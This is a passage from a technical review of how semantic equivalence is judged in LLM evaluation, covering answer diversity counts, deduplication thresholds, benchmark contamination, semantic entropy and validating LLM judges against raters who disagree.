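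The experts made 640 choices about comments on maths lessons and 458 about essay feedback. Nam and colleagues compared these choices with automatic measures using Hellinger distance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. On the maths comments, embeddings scored about 0.65, the same as giving each comment an equal chance, while GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 0.541. On essay feedback, two embedding models scored about 0.48, equal chances scored 0.493, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.374.

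This comparison puts embeddings at a disadvantage because the formula that turns their similarity scores into probabilities gives nearly equal probabilities whenever all three scores are high. If two comments score 0.9 with each other and 0.8 with the third, the third is clearly the odd one out, but the formula gives that a probability of only 0.36.

In a more convincing test, the researchers rewrote two comments in a more formal style without changing their content. Similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while those from two LLM judges changed by at most 5%. A cosine threshold may therefore merge texts partly because they are similar in style.

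### Whether a user would want both answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers themselves, then trained a classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. It matched their labels on 79% of the test pairs, although an appendix gives 71%. To count a model's distinct answers, the program compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. With the three products, the count could then depend on which members are picked as well as on the order of the answers.

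Errors in judging pairs of answers can considerably distort counts of distinct answers. Suppose a classifier wrongly matches 10% of pairs that differ in meaning and misses 20% of pairs that share a meaning, again with independent errors. On average, it would count about seven distinct answers for a model that gives ten different answers, and about two for a model that gives the same answer ten times. The measured gap between the two models would be five answers instead of nine.

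People agree fairly well on whether two responses differ, at least for some tasks. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had 22 people judge 105 pairs of responses. Half of the people decided whether a user would see a meaningful difference. The other half used a criterion for each type of task, such as whether two riddles had different creative elements. Within each half, agreement was about 90%, with an alpha of 0.67. Agreement was 99% for questions with one right answer but 74% for creative writing.

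The two halves' majority verdicts were also similar, with a correlation of 0.90. This is some evidence against the view that people need a precise criterion to agree, though there were only 15 pairs per type of task. The NoveltyBench classifier had a correlation of 0.60 with the majority verdicts of the people who got no special criterion. Embeddings reached 0.78, and LLM judges that were given each task's criterion reached 0.90 to 0.94.

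*MemBubble* (2026) has a language model sort all the answers into groups at once. This guarantees that the groups don't overlap, but the model must resolve any chains by an unstated rule. The prompt repeats NoveltyBench's definition and then tells the model to ignore additional explanations, and these instructions can conflict. For example, a visitor who has read that the library closes "At 5 p.m." would benefit from a second answer that adds that last entry is at 4:30, but the two answers would probably count as the same under the second instruction.

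Two solutions to a math problem can reach the same answer by different approaches. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to the same problem used the same approach. Two annotators judged each of the 80 pairs. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. A grader that compared only final answers would have marked every pair as equivalent.

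### Counting research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model produced 4,000 ideas on each research topic. About 200 (5%) remained after the researchers removed ideas whose similarity to another idea was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) used the same method but generated 500 ideas per topic, and 138 (28%) remained. The share of unique ideas is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many ideas the model generated.

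Some of the drop from 28% to 5% must be real, since a model that keeps going has fewer new ideas left. But each later idea is also compared with more earlier ones, so false matches may account for part of the drop. Having people check a sample of the removed ideas would help to separate real duplicates from false matches.

A proposal can also repeat one part of an earlier paper and change another. *IdeaTaste* (2026) checks the problem, motivation, approach and research plan separately, then combines them into a weighted score. In its test on automated research, human-written papers from 2026 repeated earlier approaches and plans many times more often than the AI proposals did. The two groups were much closer on problems and motivations. A single similarity score would have hidden this difference. The result is consistent with the low counts of unique ideas, because a model's proposals can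 repeat each other without repeating earlier papers.

### Choosing a threshold

*GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates new versions of maths problems, removes near-duplicates using a similarity threshold of 0.85, which it calls conservative. It cites earlier work on text similarity, but some of that work dates from 2003, long before current embedding models, and a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

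*CREDENCE* (2026) instead tested how its results changed with the threshold. It measures the share of claims extracted from a text by a program that are redundant. This share hardly changed between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, so the researchers chose 0.92. At 0.80, it rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, partly because claims such as "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" could count as duplicates. Few people would call those two equivalent, so this part of the rise is error rather than a difference of opinion.

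SemDeDup (2023), a well-known method for removing duplicates from training data, sorts documents into clusters and looks for near-duplicates within each cluster. Removing more doesn't always help. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which adapted a small model to manufacturing texts, found no further gain from D4, a more aggressive refinement of SemDeDup, though it tested this only early in training.

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue against any fixed similarity threshold, because technical documents can score highly just by sharing specialist terms. Even among matches with a similarity of at least 0.99, 37.5% were false. Their method gives each of these matches a weight of 8, and each match between 0.98 and 0.99 a weight of 7. It removes a document only if its total exceeds 10, so two near-perfect matches are enough to remove a document, but one is not. This lowered the false-positive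 rate among matches of at least 0.99 to 28.03%.

What counts as a false match depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues call pages that calculate tax in different places "semantically equivalent" because they share a template and differ only in details such as the rate. That label makes sense for someone who wants a model to see varied prose, but not for a taxpayer or a developer who wants the model to learn each rate.

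The right threshold for treating two documents as duplicates may depend on the model being trained. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that documents with the same meaning but different wording act more like exact copies when the model is larger. A developer could therefore have good reason to keep two such documents separate for a small model and merge them for a large one.

### Reworded test questions in training data

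If a benchmark's questions appear in the training data, a high score may not show general ability. Developers usually look for these questions by searching for shared strings of words, which misses reworded versions. In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that training on reworded questions raises a model's score on the originals.

The largest recent search for duplicates of test questions in training data is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched 1% of the data from the first training stage of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and all the data from later stages. They used embeddings to find the texts closest to each test question and an LLM judge to decide which were duplicates. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, the judge classed between 60% and 85% as duplicates. Every problem in MBPP,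 a set of basic programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard filters combined would have removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

These figures depend on a broad, one-way definition. A training text counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even if it poses a more general problem. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small language model, uses a narrower definition. People and an LLM judge check pairs scoring above 0.8, and they don't count related examples written independently as duplicates. The same exercise could therefore count as contamination in one paper but not in the other.

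"At least one duplicate" is also a measure that is sensitive to judge errors. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against 190 hand-labelled pairs, it marked up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. If these errors were independent, a question with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would get a false match more than 99% of the time. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, and about a quarter of CodeForces problems ended up with no match, so the final error rate must have been much lower. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the judge also missed some duplicates, but any remaining false matches would push the figures up.

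Their training experiments are better evidence that reworded questions matter. Training on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Training on the texts with the most similar embeddings, which weren't duplicates, barely changed it. But accuracy rose as much on the other half of the questions, so the gain can't show whether any particular pair is equivalent.

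*DecomposeRL* (2026) removes a training claim if its similarity is at least 0.70 to an earlier training claim or at least 0.90 to a test claim. A claim with a similarity of 0.80 to a test claim can stay, although the same score with an earlier training claim would remove it. This is a sensible way to get varied training data, but it is lenient for someone worried about leaked test questions.

### Repeating the results with a stricter filter

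Researchers can respond to contested pairs by repeating the whole analysis with a stricter definition of "same". *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing whether models answer reworded questions consistently. If a rewording changes the meaning of a question, a different answer isn't a fault in the model.

The study kept a rewording only if GPT-4.1-mini judged it equivalent and a second program found entailment in both directions. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the verdicts on 92.4% to 98.0% of them, depending on the dataset. The researchers then repeated the tests on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and required a second language model to agree that each rewording was equivalent. The table gives the percentage of problems where a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across wordings:

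| Model tested | GPT-4.1-mini only | GPT-5.4-mini must also agree | GPT-5 must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 2.66 | 2.18 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.68 | 12.62 | 13.10 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17.70 | 19.15 | 18.78 |
| Average of all 15 models | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.7 |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter, which is true for the average and for the weaker models. But when GPT-5 must agree, the apparent inconsistency falls by about half for GPT-4.1-Mini and about a third for GPT-4.1. Contested rewordings may therefore explain much of the inconsistency that remains in stronger models, though each difference is only about a dozen problems.

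Researchers who count ideas could run the same kind of check by reporting the count at several thresholds and under more than one merging rule. If 4,000 ideas were reduced to between 150 and 300 distinct ones under every reasonable choice, the claim that the model mostly repeats itself would hold. If the count ranged from 200 to 2,000, the claim would depend on how the researchers defined "the same idea".

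## Effect on measuring a model's uncertainty

Counting distinct answers also gives a rough measure of how unsure a model is. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sampled ten answers to each question in the TriviaQA quiz collection. The model gave an average of 1.89 distinct answers to questions it got right and 3.89 to questions it got wrong. But if the program that groups the answers is too strict, a model that is sure of a fact will look unsure because it words the fact in several ways.

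### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as a more informative score than the count. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "Paris" isn't a claim on its own, but it is one in reply to "What is the capital of France?"
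3. Add up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, scaled so that all the groups together have a probability of 1.
4. Take the entropy of the groups, where P(c) is the probability of group c:

−Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If every wording counts separately, the entropy is 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

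Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a version in which each group's probability is its share of the sampled answers. They found that it works about as well.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. AUROC here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. But semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. For example, a model that always says the Second World War ended in 1944 gets an uncertainty score of 0 on that question.

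### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the match

Suppose a model answers that question ten times, six times with "1945" and four times with "September 1945". If the program merges the two, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. If it keeps them apart, the entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The score of 0.67 is in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The maximum for two groups is 0.69, so the model looks almost as unsure as it could be between two answers. A model that said "1945" six times and "1944" four times would also score 0.67, but only that model has shown any doubt about the year. The doubt in the first model's score is about whether its two answers match, and it comes from the people or program comparing them.

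Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in separate groups, and the resulting entropy was high enough to flag a likely confabulation, their term for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary. They write that the exact day was probably irrelevant here but could matter in another context.

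An evaluator can measure the two kinds of doubt separately by grouping the answers twice, once strictly and once leniently. If every strict group fits inside a lenient one, then

strict entropy = lenient entropy + average entropy within the lenient groups

where the average gives each lenient group a weight equal to its probability. Take five answers of "1945", three of "September 1945" and two of "1944". Strict grouping gives an entropy of 1.03. Lenient grouping merges the first two kinds of answer and gives 0.50. The model's doubt about the year therefore accounts for 0.50 nats, and its habit of sometimes adding the month accounts for 0.53. Even someone who needs the month shouldn't read the 0.53 as ignorance, because a model that answers "1945" may know the month perfectly well. Asking for the month directly would be a better test.

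Averaging over raters would hide this difference. If half of all raters would merge "1945" and "September 1945", the entropy of the original ten answers is 0 for those raters and 0.67 for the rest, which averages to about 0.34. A model that answers "1945" nine times and "1944" once gets nearly the same score, 0.33, whichever raters group its answers.

Other models may also act on such scores. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, a language model that can't see an image sends questions about it to a second model that can. The first model receives one of the second model's sampled replies and the share of the replies that an LLM judges equivalent to that one. Suppose three of five replies place a woman "behind the man", one places her "beside the man", and one places her "next to the man, slightly behind". The score for "behind the man" could then be 3/5 or 4/5, depending on whether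 the judge counts the last reply as equivalent.

### When the order of the answers matters

Kuhn et al. and Farquhar et al. save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If the matching rule isn't transitive, the groups can then depend on the order of the answers, as counts of ideas can.

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) gives the example of a date-matching rule that lets a missing month or day match anything. The year 2000 then matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. None of the paper's tests involved dates, but such a rule can have a large effect on the entropy.

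For example, a model might say "1945" four times, "May 1945" three times and "September 1945" three times, while the program compares each new answer with the first member of each group. If the first answer is "1945", everything matches it, and the entropy is 0. If the first answer names a month, the answers naming the other month form a second group, and the entropy is 0.61. In random order, the same ten answers have a 40% chance of producing an entropy of 0 and a 60% chance of producing 0.61. The entropy of 0 is also misleading, because the model gave two different months.

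### Automatic groups and human groups

Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, using a program trained to recognize entailment on MNLI, one of the collections whose raters often disagreed. To check the program, they labelled 300 sampled answers by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on a set of questions about short passages.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test using their dataset POTATO, which has 131 questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers into groups by meaning. On questions where the person found several groups, an NLI program agreed with the person on 85% of pairs of answers, a language model asked about entailment agreed on 84%, and the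 best of five embedding-based methods agreed on 82%.

On the questions where the person put all the answers in one group, the NLI program agreed with the person on about 89% of pairs and the language model on about 80%. They put the answers in the remaining pairs in different groups. If a program wrongly puts one of ten answers in a group by itself, it splits 20% of the pairs and raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33.

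With only one annotator, nobody can tell how much of the gap is error, because a second person might also have agreed with the first on only 85% of pairs. The crowd workers who grouped answers for QUASI agreed with each other about as often, although they were sorting different material.

POTATO also shows that a model can give varied answers without being ignorant. A model that names each of the seven continents equally often when asked to name one has an entropy of 1.95, even though all its answers are correct. McCabe and colleagues accept that these scores measure the diversity of a model's answers rather than their accuracy.

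Their main concern is that ten answers are too few. A small sample misses rarer meanings, so the version of semantic entropy that uses shares of answers tends to come out too low. Part of their correction estimates the total number of meanings, seen and unseen, as

k × n / (n − f)

where n is the number of answers, k the number of groups and f the number of groups with a single answer. If a program splits nine answers of "1945" from one of "September 1945", the estimate is 2 × 10 / 9, or about 2.2 meanings. If it merges them, the estimate is 1. The correction therefore magnifies the effect of a wrong split, because an answer alone in its group looks like evidence of meanings still to be found.

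Chejarla looked for the opposite mistake, wrong merges. The study used two sets of short factual questions and grouped the answers first by nearly exact wording, then by entailment, using a small NLI program. In an audit of 200 pairs that the program had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Grouping by entailment also lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points for every method based on agreement between answers. Chejarla didn't test whether the wrong merges caused the drop, and a better program might have avoided it. But short answers contain little paraphrase to detect, so the harm from wrong merges is more likely to outweigh the benefit of correct ones.

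Wrong merges are arguably worse than wrong splits. A wrong split can make a system refuse a question it could have answered. If a program merges five answers of "1945" with five of "1944", the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0, and the system may present a guess as certain.

For short answers, the choice of model that produces the samples can matter more than how a program groups them. When Chejarla added samples from a second model, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 1.7 to 4.0 points. If a model's main answer was wrong, a new sample from the same model repeated the mistake 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 19% to 44% for a model from another family.

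### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin and colleagues introduced kernel language entropy in 2024 to avoid having to either merge or split every pair of answers. As McCabe and colleagues describe it, the method links all the answers in a network. For each pair, an NLI program classifies the relation in both directions. Each "entailment" label adds 1 to the strength of the link, each "neutral" adds 0.5 and each "contradiction" adds 0. "September 1945" entails "1945", but the reverse is neutral, so their link has a strength of 1.5 out of a possible 2.

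The next step works out how heat would spread through the network. Let L be a table with each answer's total link strength on the diagonal and minus the strength of each link everywhere else. The spread after time t is

K = e^(−tL)

The method scales K so that its diagonal adds up to 1, finds its eigenvalues λ and uses their entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, as the score. The score is low when strong links connect all the answers, because heat then spreads evenly and one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. It is high when answers contradict each other, because heat can't pass between them.

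The table compares the two scores for four sets of ten answers, using t = 0.3, the value in McCabe and colleagues' tests:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy, lenient grouping | Semantic entropy, strict grouping | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "1945" | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Six "1945", four "September 1945" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Nine "1945", one "1944" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Six "1945", four "1944" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.35 |

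The two scores use different scales, so only the order within a column matters. Strict semantic entropy doesn't distinguish a missing month from a wrong year. Kernel language entropy gives the missing month a small penalty and even one contradictory year a larger one. This order is probably right for a history quiz, but the penalty for the missing month would be too small for someone who needs the month.

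The link strengths still come from a program's output, so a strength of 1.5 doesn't mean that three quarters of people would accept the match. A developer with soft labels could instead base each link's strength on the share of raters who consider the two answers equivalent.

### Whether the comparison or the calculation matters more

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) describes every method of this kind as having two parts. One compares answers in pairs, and the other combines the comparisons into a score. Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy can use the same NLI program for the comparisons but combine the results differently. Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison is the weaker part, but that researchers have worked mostly on combining the results.

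One study tested common comparison programs by having a language model change only the key fact in correct answers, such as replacing "Charles Darwin" with "Alfred Wallace" as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The embeddings of the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, although the answers contradict each other. The study also paired the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. An NLI program gave these pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29.

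The NLI program's low score comes partly from disagreement about the criterion. One of these pairs matches "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that adds that Darwin published the book in 1859. The short answer doesn't entail the date, so the pair fails the test of mutual entailment but passes the same-fact test. But the criterion can't explain the whole result. The 0.29 averages both directions, and the longer answer nearly always entails the shorter one, so a good program should score at least about 0.5. This program must often have missed entailments that do hold.

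Hoche and colleagues then trained their own comparison program. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question ten times, and an LLM judge marked every answer right or wrong against a reference answer. Training moved the embeddings of two right answers to the same question closer together and moved apart those of a right and a wrong answer. Average similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.45 for the contradictory pairs. The pairs of unequal length scored 0.80, compared with 0.29 with the NLI program.

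The new program improved results in 120 of 126 settings, covering seven uncertainty methods and 18 pairings of a model and a dataset. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and that of the two forms of kernel language entropy rose from about 0.68 to 0.76. The gap between semantic entropy and kernel language entropy shrank from about 0.07 to 0.03, which supports the claim that the comparison of answers was the main weakness.

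Semantic entropy did much worse with an NLI program in Hoche and colleagues' tests than it did in Farquhar and colleagues' tests (0.61 against 0.79). The two studies used different models, datasets and instructions. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, while Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length. Longer answers contain more details that can block entailment in one direction.

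The threshold for merging answers also affects the results. Hoche and colleagues merge answers with a similarity above 0.5, which is only slightly above the average of 0.45 for contradictory pairs. For the version of semantic entropy that uses the share of answers in each group, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75. They kept 0.5 to avoid tuning the threshold on the test results.

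### The assumption that all correct answers match

The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable if the question asks for the capital of France, but if it asks for any continent, "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct. Training on such a question would teach the program that the two names mean the same thing.

Under this assumption, the LLM judge's decisions also determine how training treats contested pairs. If the reference answer is "September 1945", training treats "1945" as equivalent when the judge accepts it and as different when the judge rejects it. The new program therefore learns to be as strict about missing detail as the judge, although the judge was never used to compare two sampled answers.

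Hoche and colleagues' program is never trained on two wrong answers as an example of a match, but to be useful it must still recognise when a model repeats the same mistake in different words. They argue that the skill it learns in training carries over to wrong answers, and the program gives two ways of saying that Madrid is the capital of France a similarity of 0.98. This one easy example provides little evidence about wrong answers that agree only in part.

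### Judges that recognise some meanings better than others

A program may be better at matching some answers than others. It might always recognise two short answers as equivalent but often miss a match between two long ones. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, proved that this unevenness can make semantic entropy harder to estimate, even if researchers know exactly how well the program recognises each meaning. Estimation can be harder than with a program that recognises all meanings equally well, even if the uneven program recognises every meaning at least as well.

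The theorem is about weak judges, which call two answers equivalent only slightly more often when the answers share a meaning than when they don't. Yu and Liu ask how small this difference can be for the estimate to still become accurate as the number of answers, n, grows. The difference has to stay above roughly n^(−3/4) for three meanings and an even judge, and above roughly n^(−5/8) for almost every uneven judge. With 10,000 answers, and ignoring constant factors, these thresholds are about 0.001 and 0.003.

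Knowing the judge's weaknesses doesn't remove the problem, because researchers don't know which meaning each answer has. The same number of matches could come from a common meaning that the judge often misses or a rarer one that it usually recognises.

The result has little direct relevance for a developer who samples ten answers and uses a fairly good judge. It assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but in practice a judge that fails to match "1945" with "September 1945" once will probably fail every time. It also assumes that every answer has exactly one true meaning, so it doesn't cover pairs of answers that people disagree about.

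### Labels for testing uncertainty scores

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right, so they compare the model's answers with reference answers. They therefore have to decide whether answers mean the same thing at two stages, when they group the sampled answers and when they grade the model's answer. In one pilot, exact-match labels reversed the choice between confidence rules, and poor labels can also make a test of uncertainty scores misleading.

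Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. ROUGE-L combines precision and recall as token F1 does, but it counts only shared words that appear in the same order. If the reference answer is "September 1945", the wrong answer "September 1939" scores 0.5 and is counted as correct. The fuller answer "The Second World War came to an end in September 1945 when Japan formally surrendered" is right but scores only about 0.24, so it is counted as incorrect. Kuhn and colleagues got similar results with exact match and another word-based measure, but those can also give a correct answer a low score because of its wording. McCabe and colleagues used an LLM judge instead, partly because some models write longer answers than others without being less accurate.

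Grader errors that depend on answer length can make a useless uncertainty score look good. Suppose all of a model's answers are correct, half are long and half are short, and the grader wrongly rejects 60% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. An uncertainty score that measures only length would then have an AUROC of 0.77 for detecting mistakes, even though the model made none.

The result can also depend on which answer researchers grade. Semantic entropy describes a set of samples, but a system has to give the user one answer. With three samples, Chejarla found an AUROC of 0.808 when grading the most common sampled answer and 0.786 when grading a separate answer generated without random sampling. With ten samples, grading the separate answer gave the higher AUROC, 0.835 compared with 0.829. Hoche and colleagues reached the same conclusions whether they based labels on one such separate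 answer or on a majority of the samples.

A method can also score well because its grouping and the grader apply the same standard. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is clearly right on 60, with an entropy of 0, and clearly wrong on 20, with a high entropy. On the other 20, its samples mix answers like "1945" and "September 1945", and the graded answer leaves out the month. Strict grouping gives these questions the same high entropy as the wrong answers, while lenient grouping gives them 0. The AUROC is then:

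| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grouping | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Lenient grouping | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Each way of grouping answers looks perfect when the grader uses the same standard. A shared standard may explain part of Hoche and colleagues' gains. They used different LLM judges for training and testing, but both judges compared answers with a reference answer and may have been similarly lenient. A mismatch in standards may also explain part of the drop that Chejarla found, since that study graded short answers against lists of accepted names but grouped them by entailment. Grading the same answers once strictly and once leniently would show whether one method is better at detecting mistakes or only closer to the grader's standard.

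## Checking an automatic judge against people who disagree

Before relying on an LLM judge, a developer usually measures how well it agrees with gold labels pooled from several raters, as Badshah and Sajjad did for DAFE's panel of judges. The check works well on pairs like "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". On pairs that raters disagree about, a judge that reads the answers exactly as people do can lose points, and an ordinary judge can look better than people.

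### Forced to choose

Suppose two people compare "1945" with "September 1945", and both think that "same" and "different" are reasonable verdicts. The form accepts only one verdict, so one person ticks "same" and the other ticks "different". Their recorded verdicts disagree completely, even though they hold the same view. An automatic judge that would also accept both verdicts can match only one person, so it scores 50% whichever verdict it gives.

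This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Say a site tests two judges on 100 pairs of questions. The raters all agree on 60 pairs. On the other 40, every rater would accept either label, but most pick "same" when they have to choose. Judge A accepts the same labels as the raters on all 100 pairs, but picks "different" whenever it would accept both. Judge B gets 10 of the first 60 pairs wrong and accepts only "same" on the other 40.

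| Test | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority of forced answers | 60 | 90 |
| Accepts the same labels as the raters | 100 | 50 |
| Right decision if the site merges only when "different" is unreasonable | 100 | 50 |
| Right decision if the site merges whenever "same" is reasonable | 100 | 90 |

Judge B scores 30 points higher on the usual check, but judge A is better under either merging policy. The site gets this benefit only if it asks judge A to give every label it rates as reasonable. If the site asks for a single label, judge A will keep all 40 doubtful pairs apart.

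### Interpretation, error and forced choice

Guerdan and colleagues model what happens between a rater's considered view and the recorded label:

recorded shares = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who would, after careful thought, accept each possible set of labels. Only θ reflects real differences in interpretation. The table E gives the probability that a rater reports a different set by mistake, perhaps by overlooking a label. The table F gives the probability that a rater with several labels in mind picks each one when only one is allowed.

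For example, let 30% of raters accept only "same", 30% only "different" and 40% both. A fifth of those who would accept both overlook one of the labels, and each label is overlooked equally often. The reported sets are then 34% only "same", 34% only "different" and 32% both. If three quarters of the raters who report both choose "different" when forced, the recorded share for "same" is

0.34 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.42

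The gold label is therefore "different", although 70% of raters would accept "same" on reflection, exactly as many as would accept "different".

The model assumes that E and F are the same for everyone who rates a given item. Guerdan and colleagues concede that this may not hold in practice. It probably wouldn't hold for the four Quora raters, since a strict rater is likely to resolve doubts differently from a lenient one.

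Their proposed check compares response sets directly. For each label, it takes the share of raters whose set includes the label and the share of the judge's repeated runs that include it, then adds up the squared differences. In the example, 0.70 of raters accept each label. If a judge accepts "same" in nine of ten runs and "different" in five, its score is

(0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.08

A perfect match scores 0.

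### How far the usual check can go wrong

The published version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by the usual check performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the usual check on a task about toxic comments, and Mistral Small came seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues instead compared the judges' decisions about which comments to remove with people's, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with people. But the researchers had deliberately sampled comments with low agreement for this task, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary comments.

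Judges also differ in how they handle a forced choice. On a task about whether summaries are fluent, the estimated probability that a judge would also accept "fluent" after choosing "not fluent" ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. This difference alone can lead a developer to choose a worse judge, even if people's forced answers reflect their views perfectly. Under that assumption, GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to the human vote shares by one measure of distance, but using it instead of the best judge would have added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

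The study's main weakness is that its human response sets are simulated. The datasets contained only forced answers, so the researchers assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis with a range of values for this probability, taken from the judges' behaviour. The response-set check chose better judges than any other measure at every value, but this result follows partly from the design, because the researchers also defined good performance by response sets. The study is better evidence that the usual check can fail than of how often it fails.

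Developers who already have forced answers can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use those ratings to estimate how people convert one kind into the other. In the simulations, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing the conversion exactly. Without any paired ratings, comparing vote shares is usually better than comparing majority labels. The best way to measure the distance between vote shares is unsettled. The paper recommends a version of Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the project's documentation recommends the related Jensen-Shannon divergence.

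The documentation also says that the ranking of judges stays stable when raters make mistakes. The supporting simulation used judges whose differences from people were unrelated to the raters' errors. If hurried raters and one of the judges both treat words shared by two answers as a sign of equivalence, that judge will look better than it is.

Response sets become unwieldy on long scales. A five-point scale allows 31 different sets, and the eleven-point scale for the Quora pairs would allow 2,047. Guerdan and colleagues reduced five-point scales to two categories.

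### A pooled label is easier to match than a person

The usual check can also flatter a judge. Suppose that, on every pair in a sample, each rater independently has a 0.8 chance of saying "same". Two raters then agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Suppose each rater independently has an 80% chance of saying that two answers mean the same thing. Two raters then agree with each other 68% of the time, and the majority of five raters says "same" 94% of the time. A judge that behaves exactly like one more rater agrees with that majority 77% of the time. A developer who compares 77% with 68% might conclude that the judge is better than people, but a sixth person would also score 77%.

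*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in software engineering, where researchers use LLM judges to rate code and the text that describes it. The paper reanalysed three collections of human ratings: 1,163 code summaries rated by three people each, 400 commit messages (notes that describe a change to a program) rated by six, and 124 pieces of code rated for readability by nine.

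Their fairer comparison holds out each rater in turn and measures agreement with the median of the others. The judge's agreement with the pooled label can then be set against a person's agreement with a similar label. All the figures are Krippendorff's alphas:

| Task and judge | Between individual raters | Held-out rater with the others' median | Judge with the pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a commit message explains the reason for a change (GPT-4) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
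| Readability of code (Mistral Large) | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Both judges appear to beat people when the only benchmark is agreement between individual raters. Both do worse than the held-out raters, one slightly and the other clearly, though the readability difference isn't statistically significant. The correction can therefore change the conclusion even when nobody has singled out the contested items.

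An earlier study of the same commit messages made the less fair comparison. According to He and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the average of six raters about as well as two raters matched each other, and took this as evidence that GPT-4 performed comparably to the raters.

### Items chosen because people disagreed

Holding out a rater isn't enough for a developer who wants to know how well a judge does on contested items, because the raters' disagreement determines which items count as contested.

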